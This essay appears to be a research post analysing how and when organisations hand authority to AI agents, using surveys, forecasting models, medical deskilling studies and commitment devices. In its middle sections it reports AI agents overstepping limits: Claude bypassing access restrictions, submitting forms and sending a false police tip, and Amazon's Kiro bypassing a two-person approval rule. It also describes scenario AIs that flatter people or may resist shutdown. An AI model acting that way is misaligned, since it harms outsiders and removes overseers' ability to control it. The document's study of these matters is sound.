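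Claude Code's surge in users came in the same weeks as OpenClaw's, and its longest turns became shorter during that time. Under the old default, new users began by approving each action, and only about 20% of their sessions skipped this. If the same people arrived today, most would start in auto mode. The default therefore determines how much authority imitators hand over on their first day, and a success that attracts a million new users leads them to hand over much more if the product starts by letting the agent act unless stopped than if it starts by requiring approval for each action.

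### What companies permit

Companies have more to lose than individuals, and survey results conflict on what they let agents do. The technology publication VentureBeat has asked firms whether agents may change their production systems (the ones customers depend on) after automated tests, without human review. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 66% of 157 firms allowed this for low-risk agents or were building systems to allow it within a year. The July figure was 75%. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports that it fell to 56% in August. The share of firms that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

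The headline figures combine firms that already allowed such changes with firms that were working towards it. In August, 32% of firms using autonomous agents were in the first group and 24% in the second. In June, the figures were 34% and 33%. If the June survey also left out firms without agents, the share already allowing such changes barely moved, and most of the decline was in firms' plans.

August's sample had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with autonomous agents. July's had 108 in total. If the same proportion of them had agents, the margin of error on the 19-point fall is about 13 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But both samples were self-selected, and different people answered each month. The figure also fell from 88% to 61% among respondents with the final say over buying AI, so their larger share of August's sample doesn't explain the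 fall. The overall figure rose nine points and then fell 19 in two months. Few firms rewrite their rules that quickly, so some of the movement probably comes from who happened to answer.

Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that, in the July survey, firms whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in use were moving faster than others to take humans out of these decisions. Over the same month, the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests rose from 5% to 13%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes this rise mainly to firms that hadn't yet had such a failure.

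A firm whose agents change its live systems every day has many more opportunities for a failure than a firm with one small trial, so the firms keenest on automation will tend to have the most failures. This pattern therefore doesn't show that failures encourage delegation, but it would be hard to explain if failures had strongly discouraged firms from delegating. Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual users.

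A survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, comes closer to measuring authority itself. Respondents reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, and only 13% of respondents relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents. In the long term, they expected a 60/40 balance in favour of human involvement for business applications and an even balance for IT and customer support. That would be a fairly modest reduction in human involvement. But few managers can know what share of agents' decisions people verify, so the 69% is probably a rough guess.

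According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Decrypt reported in October, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. AI can therefore write most of the code without having authority over most of the decisions. Someone may also have reviewed the remaining 12% of changes before they went live, so that figure doesn't measure unsupervised work. "Steering" could mean anything from designing the change to correcting the agent once.

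Companies also feel pressure to drop human approval for reasons unrelated to AI successes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but code review held up much of the gain. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A manager could respond by hiring reviewers or, more cheaply in the short run, by letting more changes through without review. The extra revisions are a good argument against skipping review, because they show that human reviewers were still finding problems.

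### Taking authority back

By their own accounts, firms often withdraw AI agents. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by Sinch, a company that sells customer-messaging services, in which 74% of firms had rolled back agents. In the same survey, 98% of firms were increasing their investment in AI during 2026, and 62% had agents in production. A firm that withdraws one faulty agent and launches three others counts as a rollback in this survey, although its machines may have more authority than before. Some firms may also have repaired an agent and restored it with the same permissions.

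Anthropic withdrew authority from its own models twice in 2026, first after incidents in which Claude reached live systems during cybersecurity tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones while it improved its defences.

The second came in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some cases involved American government websites. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the police called the two-month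 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic considered these incidents much less severe than the earlier ones, yet this restriction covered all kinds of internal evaluation, not just cybersecurity tests. Repetition may explain the broader restriction, as it may in the case of Waymo's construction zones. The incidents also affected outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test. And the restriction was less disruptive than restricting a product would be, because a laboratory can build imitation websites for its tests, but an agent booking a customer's flight has to use the real website.

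On 22 October, thirteen days after the report, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Although the suspension had reduced Claude's authority in the company's own tests, the new default would increase it in customers' work. The two decisions may be consistent, since auto mode has a classifier to block dangerous actions and the company had evidence that users rarely blocked them. But a researcher who recorded only the suspension would conclude that failures reduce delegation, and would miss that delegation kept growing elsewhere; recording only the new default would hide the reduction.

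## Forecasting delegation while AI advances quickly

Companies may have to reconsider their machines' permissions far more often in a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. One may already have begun. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that AI has started to speed up AI research noticeably. But Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

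Takeoff forecasts mostly concern capability. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could pass that point and still have an engineer approve every change, or it could stop checking years earlier, like the Claude Code users who bypassed all permission checks. The group's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is reasonable for forecasting capability, but how much authority machines get depends largely on human decisions, such as whether to slow AI down.

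Permissions also affect what happens when an agent fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that the same model can fail differently at the same task, depending on how much it does between human checks. In one incident, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A more capable agent without those rights might have done no damage.

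Human reviewers don't speed up as machines do, so they can check a smaller share of the machines' work. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), people need several days to double-check what a leading model does in one. If they need three, a full-time reviewer can check a third of one agent's work, or a thirtieth of the work of ten agents. In the ten-agent case, by Aghion and Tirole's formula, the machines effectively decide the other 97%. Rapid AI progress can therefore give machines more real authority even if nobody changes a rule or sees an impressive success.

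### A model with drift and jumps

A forecast of delegation has to separate the effect of successes from growth that would happen anyway. A simple model does this using the log-odds of the delegated share, s, which is the share of some kind of decision that machines carry out without approval. The odds are s/(1 − s), so a share of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. After t months,

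ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + mt + kjn

The share starts at s₀ and drifts by m a month because of lower costs, better models and familiarity. The number of successes so far is n. Each success makes the share jump by j, and a fraction k of that jump lasts. If an average of r successes arrive a month, n averages rt after t months.

Using log-odds keeps the share between 0 and 100%, and a given jump moves the share most when it is near 50%. A jump of 0.2 takes the share from 20% to 23%, from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to just under 92%.

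Suppose the share starts at 20%, the drift is 0.05 a month, and four successes during the year add 0.2 each. The starting log-odds are −1.39, and a year of drift adds 0.60.

| What happens to the jumps | Lasting effect of four successes | Log-odds after a year | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fade completely | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| Half of each fades | 0.4 | −0.39 | 40% |
| They last | 0.8 | 0.01 | 50% |

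If the jumps last, each success causes a step change. If they fade completely, the successes only bring some delegation forward.

Several step changes can look like an acceleration. Four lasting jumps a year add an average of 0.067 a month, more than the drift. An analyst with only yearly figures would see faster growth but not the jumps. If a takeoff doubled the number of successes to eight and their jumps lasted, the share would reach 69%.

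The final share doesn't show how lasting the jumps were, because two successes with lasting jumps also give 40%. Chance also affects the final share. If successes arrive at random, averaging four a year, there is about an 80% probability of two to six successes in a year. With lasting jumps, that range alone would put the final share anywhere from 40% to 60%.

### Which inputs are guesses

An organisation can count its starting share from its own records, and can estimate the drift if those records cover a long enough period before the successes. The 0.05 in the example is a guess. The share of Claude Code users with a rule that skips some approvals was growing about three times as fast in mid-2026, but that is a share of users, not decisions.

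The number of successes in a takeoff is also a guess, partly because someone has to decide what counts as a success. More successes might mean a smaller jump from each. For example, the first AI proof of a famous conjecture may change an observer's opinion of AI a lot, but the tenth probably won't.

The best evidence for the size of a jump comes from the laboratory. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the log-odds of delegating by about 0.17. The jump of 0.2 in the example therefore roughly matches a success that raises people's estimate by 12 points. On a different task, the same 10-point gain adds only about 0.05 to the log-odds, so four such successes would leave the share at 36% after a year even if their effects lasted.

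The historical cases don't give a clear estimate of the jump, j. The contest at IBM had no visible effect on the growth of algorithmic trading, and the surge of interest in OpenClaw appears in bookmarks rather than in permissions granted. For a success that people only read about, j could be close to zero.

The cases are more informative about how long authority lasts, but they don't support a single value of k. Patriot kept its wartime authority for 12 years, then lost it within weeks of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Failures therefore need their own term. If one failure lowers the log-odds by 0.6, three times what a success adds, it cancels three of the year's four successes.

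Better AI models also raise both the drift and the number of successes, so the two inputs aren't independent. There is no established forecasting model to use instead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how delegation to AI develops over time as one of the questions researchers still need to study.

### Why a jump might last

Taking authority back from a machine is worthwhile only if people can still do the work. The best measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

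*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study at four Polish centres, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

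A fall in human skill can justify leaving a machine in charge, even if the machine hasn't improved. For example, a machine that would find adenomas in 25% of patients on its own would have done worse than these doctors before the centres introduced AI, but better than them a few months later.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

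| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final results differed significantly from its first. But the study didn't replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. Their results are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

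A three-year study in Japan also found no decline in doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found more of the larger growths and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so doctors' choices about when to use the AI could also have contributed to the difference. If the letter is right, a hospital that counted only adenomas would have judged the AI a success even though doctors using it were missing more serious growths.

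The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill is mixed, and the Norwegian result suggests that doctors may be able to recover any skill they lose over a few months of use. Recovery may be harder after many years. By 2003 the Army had used less experienced Patriot crews for more than a decade, and changing a setting would not have restored their judgement.

Staff cuts can make a jump in delegation last even if nobody's skill declines. Suppose a firm dismisses its invoice clerks after an AI agent performs well for a year, and the agent then starts making costly mistakes. Hiring and training new clerks would cost £60,000 and save £4,000 a month after wages, so the firm would recover its money in 15 months. But if it expects a much better agent in six months, the clerks would save only £24,000 before then, so it makes sense to keep the current agent. In a takeoff, a better model is always months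 away, so firms may rarely find it worthwhile to rebuild their staff.

Organisations also rebuild their systems around machines, which can make delegation hard to reverse. An airline that wanted its flight engineers back would need aircraft with somewhere for them to work, and a stock exchange that wanted people to approve each order would have to slow down the whole market. Because this rebuilding can take years, delegation that depends on it is also unlikely to increase suddenly.

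### When authority is a reward

Authority can also become entrenched because an organisation has promised it. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who repeatedly face the same choice of projects. The boss has the formal right to choose, while the subordinate knows which projects are available but has personal favourites. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) explains that the boss can't reward good advice with money, so offers the subordinate freedom in future choices instead.

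The boss promises the subordinate more say over later projects if a recommendation turns out well for the firm, and less if it turns out badly. To keep the subordinate motivated, the boss has to keep adding to these promises until the subordinate has either complete freedom or none, and from then on the boss approves everything or rejects everything. Breaking the promise would hurt the firm more than keeping it, because subordinates who can't rely on promises stop considering the firm's interests.

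Kellogg Insight gives the example of the mail-order catalogue of Sears, the American department store. The catalogue once brought in a huge part of the company's revenue, and its managers gained power every year. By the early 1990s it was losing a lot of money, but the company's leaders could no longer overrule the catalogue's managers.

The model doesn't apply directly to software, because a firm doesn't have to promise an AI agent anything to get it to process invoices. It better fits the people who work with the agent, such as an automation team that has earned the right to run its systems without interference. It would also fit an AI that wanted influence for its own purposes, like the most advanced one in *AI 2027*.

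In the model, two identical firms can end up at opposite extremes of delegation because their subordinates' first few projects happened to turn out differently. Once authority has settled, further results no longer change it. If an organisation's machines lose no permissions even after serious failures, their authority may be entrenched in this way.

### What published scenarios assume about handover

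*AI 2027* starts with personal assistants that ask users to confirm purchases. In a footnote, it predicts that people will get used to letting assistants make small purchases without approval over the next few years, as the assistants become more reliable and earn trust. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, which can make purchases through a user's connected accounts, to subscribers paying $20 a month. This is a step towards the prediction, but users would be giving the agents much less authority if they still had to confirm each purchase.

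The largest handover takes place inside a fictional company, OpenBrain. The scenario measures the company's takeoff with a multiplier on its algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | People's role at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | They use AI as coding assistants |
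| January 2027 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most can no longer contribute usefully |
| September 2027 | about 50 | They can barely follow the work |

By June, 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 write, test and release code by themselves. OpenBrain's leaders are sceptical of its strategic advice at first, but defer to it more as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge. Its short-term record is therefore weak evidence that it deserves authority over long-term decisions.

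By September, the staff oversee the AIs much as a board of directors oversees a company. People still have formal authority, but most of the real authority has moved to the AIs. Public success plays little part in this, because OpenBrain keeps its best models secret. When it releases a cheaper one, 60% of Americans disapprove of the company and 25% approve. The AIs' track record matters because a few insiders see it and can act on it.

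In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4, its most capable model, is pursuing its own goals, and shuts it down. In the other, the company keeps using it. In a January 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that Agent-4 would resist being shut down. If it did, how long it kept its authority would depend partly on its own actions.

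Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower handover in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose some influence over these institutions, even if each replacement looks sensible. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For instance, companies that no longer need workers may gain political influence and use it to shape the rules for AI.

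In terms of the drift-and-jump model, this handover requires only steady drift and very little reversal, so it could happen without a takeoff or a celebrated success. People could use reliable AI to notice what they were losing and defend their interests, but that would help only if they acted while they still had enough influence to change course.

Forecasters have argued more about the speed of *AI 2027* than about its account of how humans hand over authority. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected superhuman coders to arrive later than in the scenario because of research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, it wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions had come close to reality. During 2025, several of the people who wrote the scenario moved towards FutureSearch's later dates, and in early 2026 two of them moved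 back towards earlier ones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also published a simple forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that engineers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain is the speed multiple minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates imply an Automated Coder in about May 2028.

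The starting point is uncertain. METR measured speeds of 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, though it thought these figures were too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast date by about a year, and starting from 4 would bring it forward by about eight months. Even if we knew the date precisely, we still wouldn't know how many of the AI's changes engineers would let through unchecked.

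### Have the proofs of 2026 changed anything?

AI's mathematical successes in late 2026 were visible and very impressive. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question related to P versus NP and open since the 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result the most important in the field so far that year. GeekRadar reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December.

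There is little sign yet that these results led anyone to give AI more authority, but the latest is only a day old. In mathematics, people can also benefit from a machine's work without trusting the machine, because other mathematicians or a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify the result. A manager deciding whether to let an AI agent send emails has no equivalent check, so a proof is weak evidence for that decision.

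The VP ≠ VNP proofs are unlikely to explain OpenAI's rollout of Dots. The wider release came nine days after the proofs, but the company had already launched the agents for higher-paying customers in September.

Researchers could use the proofs from internal models to separate the effect of news about an AI success from the effect of a better product. A success and a better model usually arrive together, but customers couldn't use these models, so they heard the news without any improvement in the products they had. Researchers could compare users' permission settings before and after each announcement, in products whose defaults stayed the same. The November proofs are less useful because OpenAI released new models the same month.

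Theoretical computer scientists have responded mainly by protecting human understanding. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, offered authors optional, purely advisory feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini for its 2026 meeting (*Experimental Program*). Under the 2027 rules, which the programme committee sets out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), both authors and reviewers may use AI. But each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

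By November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If reviewers have the same total time as before, each paper gets about half as much of it. Reviewers may then rely more on AI, which would give it more real authority over what the conference accepts. The video works against this because at least one person must be able to explain the result, although an author could memorise an explanation written by AI.

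In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow reports that some theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. These measures would still let researchers use AI, but they make it more likely that the field will keep people who can check what AI produces. The conference drew up its rules before the November proofs, so it was responding to the growing volume of AI-assisted work rather than to those results.

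### What to measure

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI, and public opinion. None of these quantities measures how much authority people delegate to machines. An organisation that wants to forecast how much authority it will delegate could record the following.

| What to record | When | Sign that a jump will last |
|---|---|---|
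| Share of high-stakes decisions made without approval | Every month | It rises after a success and stays above the old trend |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Every quarter | It falls while the written permissions stay the same |
| How well staff work without the machine | Twice a year | They do worse than the machine, having once done better |
| Time needed to restore human approval | Once a year, in a drill | It is longer than the organisation could afford to stop work |
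| Permissions before and after each serious failure | After each failure | They don't change |

The drill is probably the most useful of these, because managers may not know how dependent they are on the machine until they try to work without it. It also gives staff some practice.

Public forecasts need questions that outsiders can settle from published evidence. These three cover a default, a requirement for human understanding, and how much work people still guide.

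1. Will Claude Code still act without approval by default on 30 June 2027? The answer is yes if Anthropic's public documentation on that date shows that a new session on an individual paid plan, with no settings changed, can edit files and run commands without a person approving each action. Checks by another AI model don't count as human approval. If the product no longer exists under any name, the answer is no. About 90% is a reasonable starting estimate, because Anthropic has both test results and a commercial reason in favour of the current default, but a serious accident could change it.

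2. Will STOC 2028 require an author to explain each paper? The answer is yes if the official submission rules, as published by 31 December 2027, require at least one human author of every paper to explain it in a video, talk or interview before the committee's final decision. An optional explanation doesn't count. If there are no published rules by that date, the question is void. About 70% seems reasonable. The committee calls the current rules experimental, but the problem they address will probably grow.

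3. Will people guide a much smaller share of Google DeepMind's code changes by late 2027? The answer is yes if the first figure that Google or DeepMind publishes between 1 September and 31 December 2027, for the share of DeepMind's code changes that need a human to steer or contribute, is 75% or lower. The midpoint counts if the company gives a range. If it publishes no figure, or defines the share differently, the question is void.

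The 75% threshold in the third question comes from the drift-and-jump model. In October 2026, about 12% of changes needed no such help. With the example's inputs, drift alone would raise that share to 20% in a year, leaving people involved in 80% of changes. Adding four successes would leave people involved in 73% if the jumps half faded, or 64% if they lasted. A result above 75% would suggest that successes had little lasting effect or that drift was slower than the example assumes. A result of 75% or lower could also come from faster drift alone, which is quite likely in a takeoff, so a reasonable starting estimate is about 60%.

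## Commitments that hold after a success

An organisation that expects a success to bring pressure for more delegation can set a limit beforehand. Such a commitment is hard to design, because a success gives people two reasons to lift the limit. The publicity makes customers, investors and staff want more from the machine, but their demand has no bearing on whether the machine is safe. The success is also some evidence that the limit was too strict. A good commitment should let the organisation revise the limit in response to that evidence, but not in response to demand alone.

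Suppose a board is deciding whether an AI agent may sign contracts without approval. Removing the approval step would save the company £1 million, but the board sees a 4% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, which would cost £50 million. The expected loss is £2 million, so the board keeps the approval step. The agent then negotiates a large deal that gets into the newspapers. A sound agent would have managed this 90% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time, so the chance of a flaw falls to 2.7% and the expected loss to £1.35 million. That is still more than the saving, so the approval step is still worth keeping. But if the publicity has made removing it worth another £500,000 to the board members personally, they will probably remove it.

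A second, independent success of the same kind would cut the chance of a flaw to 1.8% and the expected loss to about £910,000. Lifting the limit would then be right, so a permanent ban would be a mistake. The board needs a commitment that keeps the limit in place after the first success but allows it to be lifted after the second.

### Plans that later look worth breaking

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can have good reason to break its own plan even if its goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People build there anyway, because they foresee that dams will be worth the money once the houses are standing. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

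A company's safety promise can have the same weakness. Suppose a company promises to stop developing its models if its safeguards fall behind, and the promise helps it recruit cautious researchers and persuade governments that they needn't regulate it. Once the researchers have joined and the governments have moved on to other issues, the company has had most of the benefit, but keeping the promise still requires the same sacrifice.

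A success makes such a promise easier to break because it also brings new information, which gives the company a respectable reason for the change. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason or the cost of keeping the promise persuaded the company. They could judge better if the company had stated in advance what evidence would change its mind.

Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that giving up an option can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. The tactic depends on the enemy seeing the fire and on the bridge being hard to rebuild.

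Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is about people who expect their own judgement to fail temporarily. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him until the ship has passed the Sirens. The arrangement works because only the crew can untie him and because they do so at a fixed location, whatever he thinks at the time.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more sceptical about applying this idea to politics, because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Many limits on machines also bind people other than those who set them. A board that sets a ten-year limit mostly binds its successors, who will know more about the technology.

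### Six devices and how they fail

The most direct commitment is an evidence threshold, which states in advance what results will lift the limit. Aviation regulators used one when they tied longer ocean routes to engine shutdown rates. Thresholds are weaker for AI because a developer can tune a model to the test or replace the model after it passes. The tests may also be inconclusive.

Waiting periods let the excitement fade and give flaws time to appear. If a flaw causes a visible failure once every two months on average, a three-month wait will reveal it 78% of the time. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested a two-year delay before new economic policy rules take effect.

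AI developers may replace a model before a long wait is over. If the wait restarts with each new version, no version ever gets permission. If the wait doesn't restart, the permission is based on software that nobody uses any more. The Pentagon faces a similar problem. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, while companies release new models many times a year.

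An independent decision-maker gains less from lifting the limit. Many countries dealt with time inconsistency over inflation by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. But formal independence may not be enough. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the right to dismiss him, but the company couldn't operate without the staff who opposed it.

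When an AI system's permission expires, authority returns to people unless somebody renews it. This counters the slow drift of authority towards machines, but renewal can become a habit. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, many of which were set to expire in 2005. It then made most of those powers permanent and kept extending others, some of which lapsed only in 2020.

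Limits on scope confine the machine to certain tasks or places. They work best when anyone can see where the boundary is, as with Waymo's ban from freeways. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a much vaguer boundary, since people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A limit should also be hard to lift by accident, unlike the launcher setting that was supposed to stop Patriot from firing.

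Penalties must rise with the gains from a breach. In the example of the two competing trading firms, each gained £2 million a year by removing human approval. If a regulator catches one breach in five, the fine must exceed £10 million to deter them. Suppose both firms then conclude from a success that accidents cost £1 million a year instead of £3 million. The gain from a breach rises to £4 million, and the old fine no longer deters them. A fixed penalty lets firms change course when they have evidence that accidents cost less, but it fails just as easily when they are relying only on publicity.

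### Planned reviews

An evidence threshold can still mislead people if they check it too often. Suppose clerks make errors in 5% of payments, and a firm will remove approval if its agent proves more accurate. The firm reviews the agent after every 400 payments, up to 2,000. After n payments, it calculates

z = (0.05n − errors)/√(n × 0.05 × 0.95)

The numerator is how many fewer errors the agent made than clerks would have made on average, and the denominator is the typical random variation in that number. In a single test at the usual 5% level, the firm would conclude that the difference was real if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

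If the agent is exactly as accurate as the clerks, one test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that at least one of five tests will do so about 14% of the time. Half of these errors favour the agent, so its chance of a false pass rises from 2.5% to about 7%. If the firm tests only for an advantage at the 5% level, accepting any z above 1.64, the chance of a false pass over the five reviews is about 13%.

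*A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) proposed a standard that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. It keeps the chance of wrongly finding a difference at 5% across all five reviews combined.

| Payments reviewed | Errors expected from clerks | Most errors allowed if z must reach 1.96 | O'Brien–Fleming boundary for z | Most errors allowed under O'Brien–Fleming |
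|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 11 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 800 | 40 | 27 | 3.23 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 45 | 2.63 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 62 | 2.28 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 2.04 | 80 |

In this example, the O'Brien–Fleming standard requires the agent to have made about 20 fewer errors than the clerks at whichever review it passes. That is nearly impossible after 400 payments, however good the first month looks. But an agent with a 2% error rate would make about 16 errors in 800 payments and would usually pass at the second review. One with a 4% error rate would have a roughly even chance of passing by the last review.

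After a visible success, people may want an extra review just when the agent's record looks its best. Lan and DeMets (1983) showed in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* how to adjust a trial's stopping boundaries if the number or dates of the reviews change. Their method assumes that the results don't influence the dates, so it doesn't cover a review prompted by a success. A firm could instead allow unscheduled reviews to reduce the agent's authority but never to extend it.

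The boundaries control only the risk of wrong conclusions due to chance. They don't help if the 2,000 payments came from easy suppliers, or if the developer changed the agent halfway through. They also count all the agent's errors equally, so an agent could pass with 80 errors even if one of them bankrupted the firm.

### What happened to company promises

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, explained the new principles in *Responsible AI* (2025). They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They also noted that billions of people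 now used AI.

Google's main stated reason for dropping its weapons pledge was rivalry between countries, and the only success involved was AI's general spread. Google had never said what evidence would justify lifting the pledge, so it could drop it without showing that AI weapons had become any safer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust those requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

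Stating the exception in advance is better than inventing one later. But if every leading company has the same exception, one careless release can loosen the rules at all of them, much as one manager's decision set off the chain in Granovetter's model. To use the exception, a company also has to judge rivals whose safeguards it can't inspect.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was closer to a true commitment. The company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to add protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that run the model.

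On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a weaker promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Rivalry was again the main reason, but the testing problem was real, because an evidence threshold is hard to defend when nobody can tell which side of it a model is on.

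Three days later, Anthropic kept a different commitment, with serious consequences for the company. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic later challenged the label in court.

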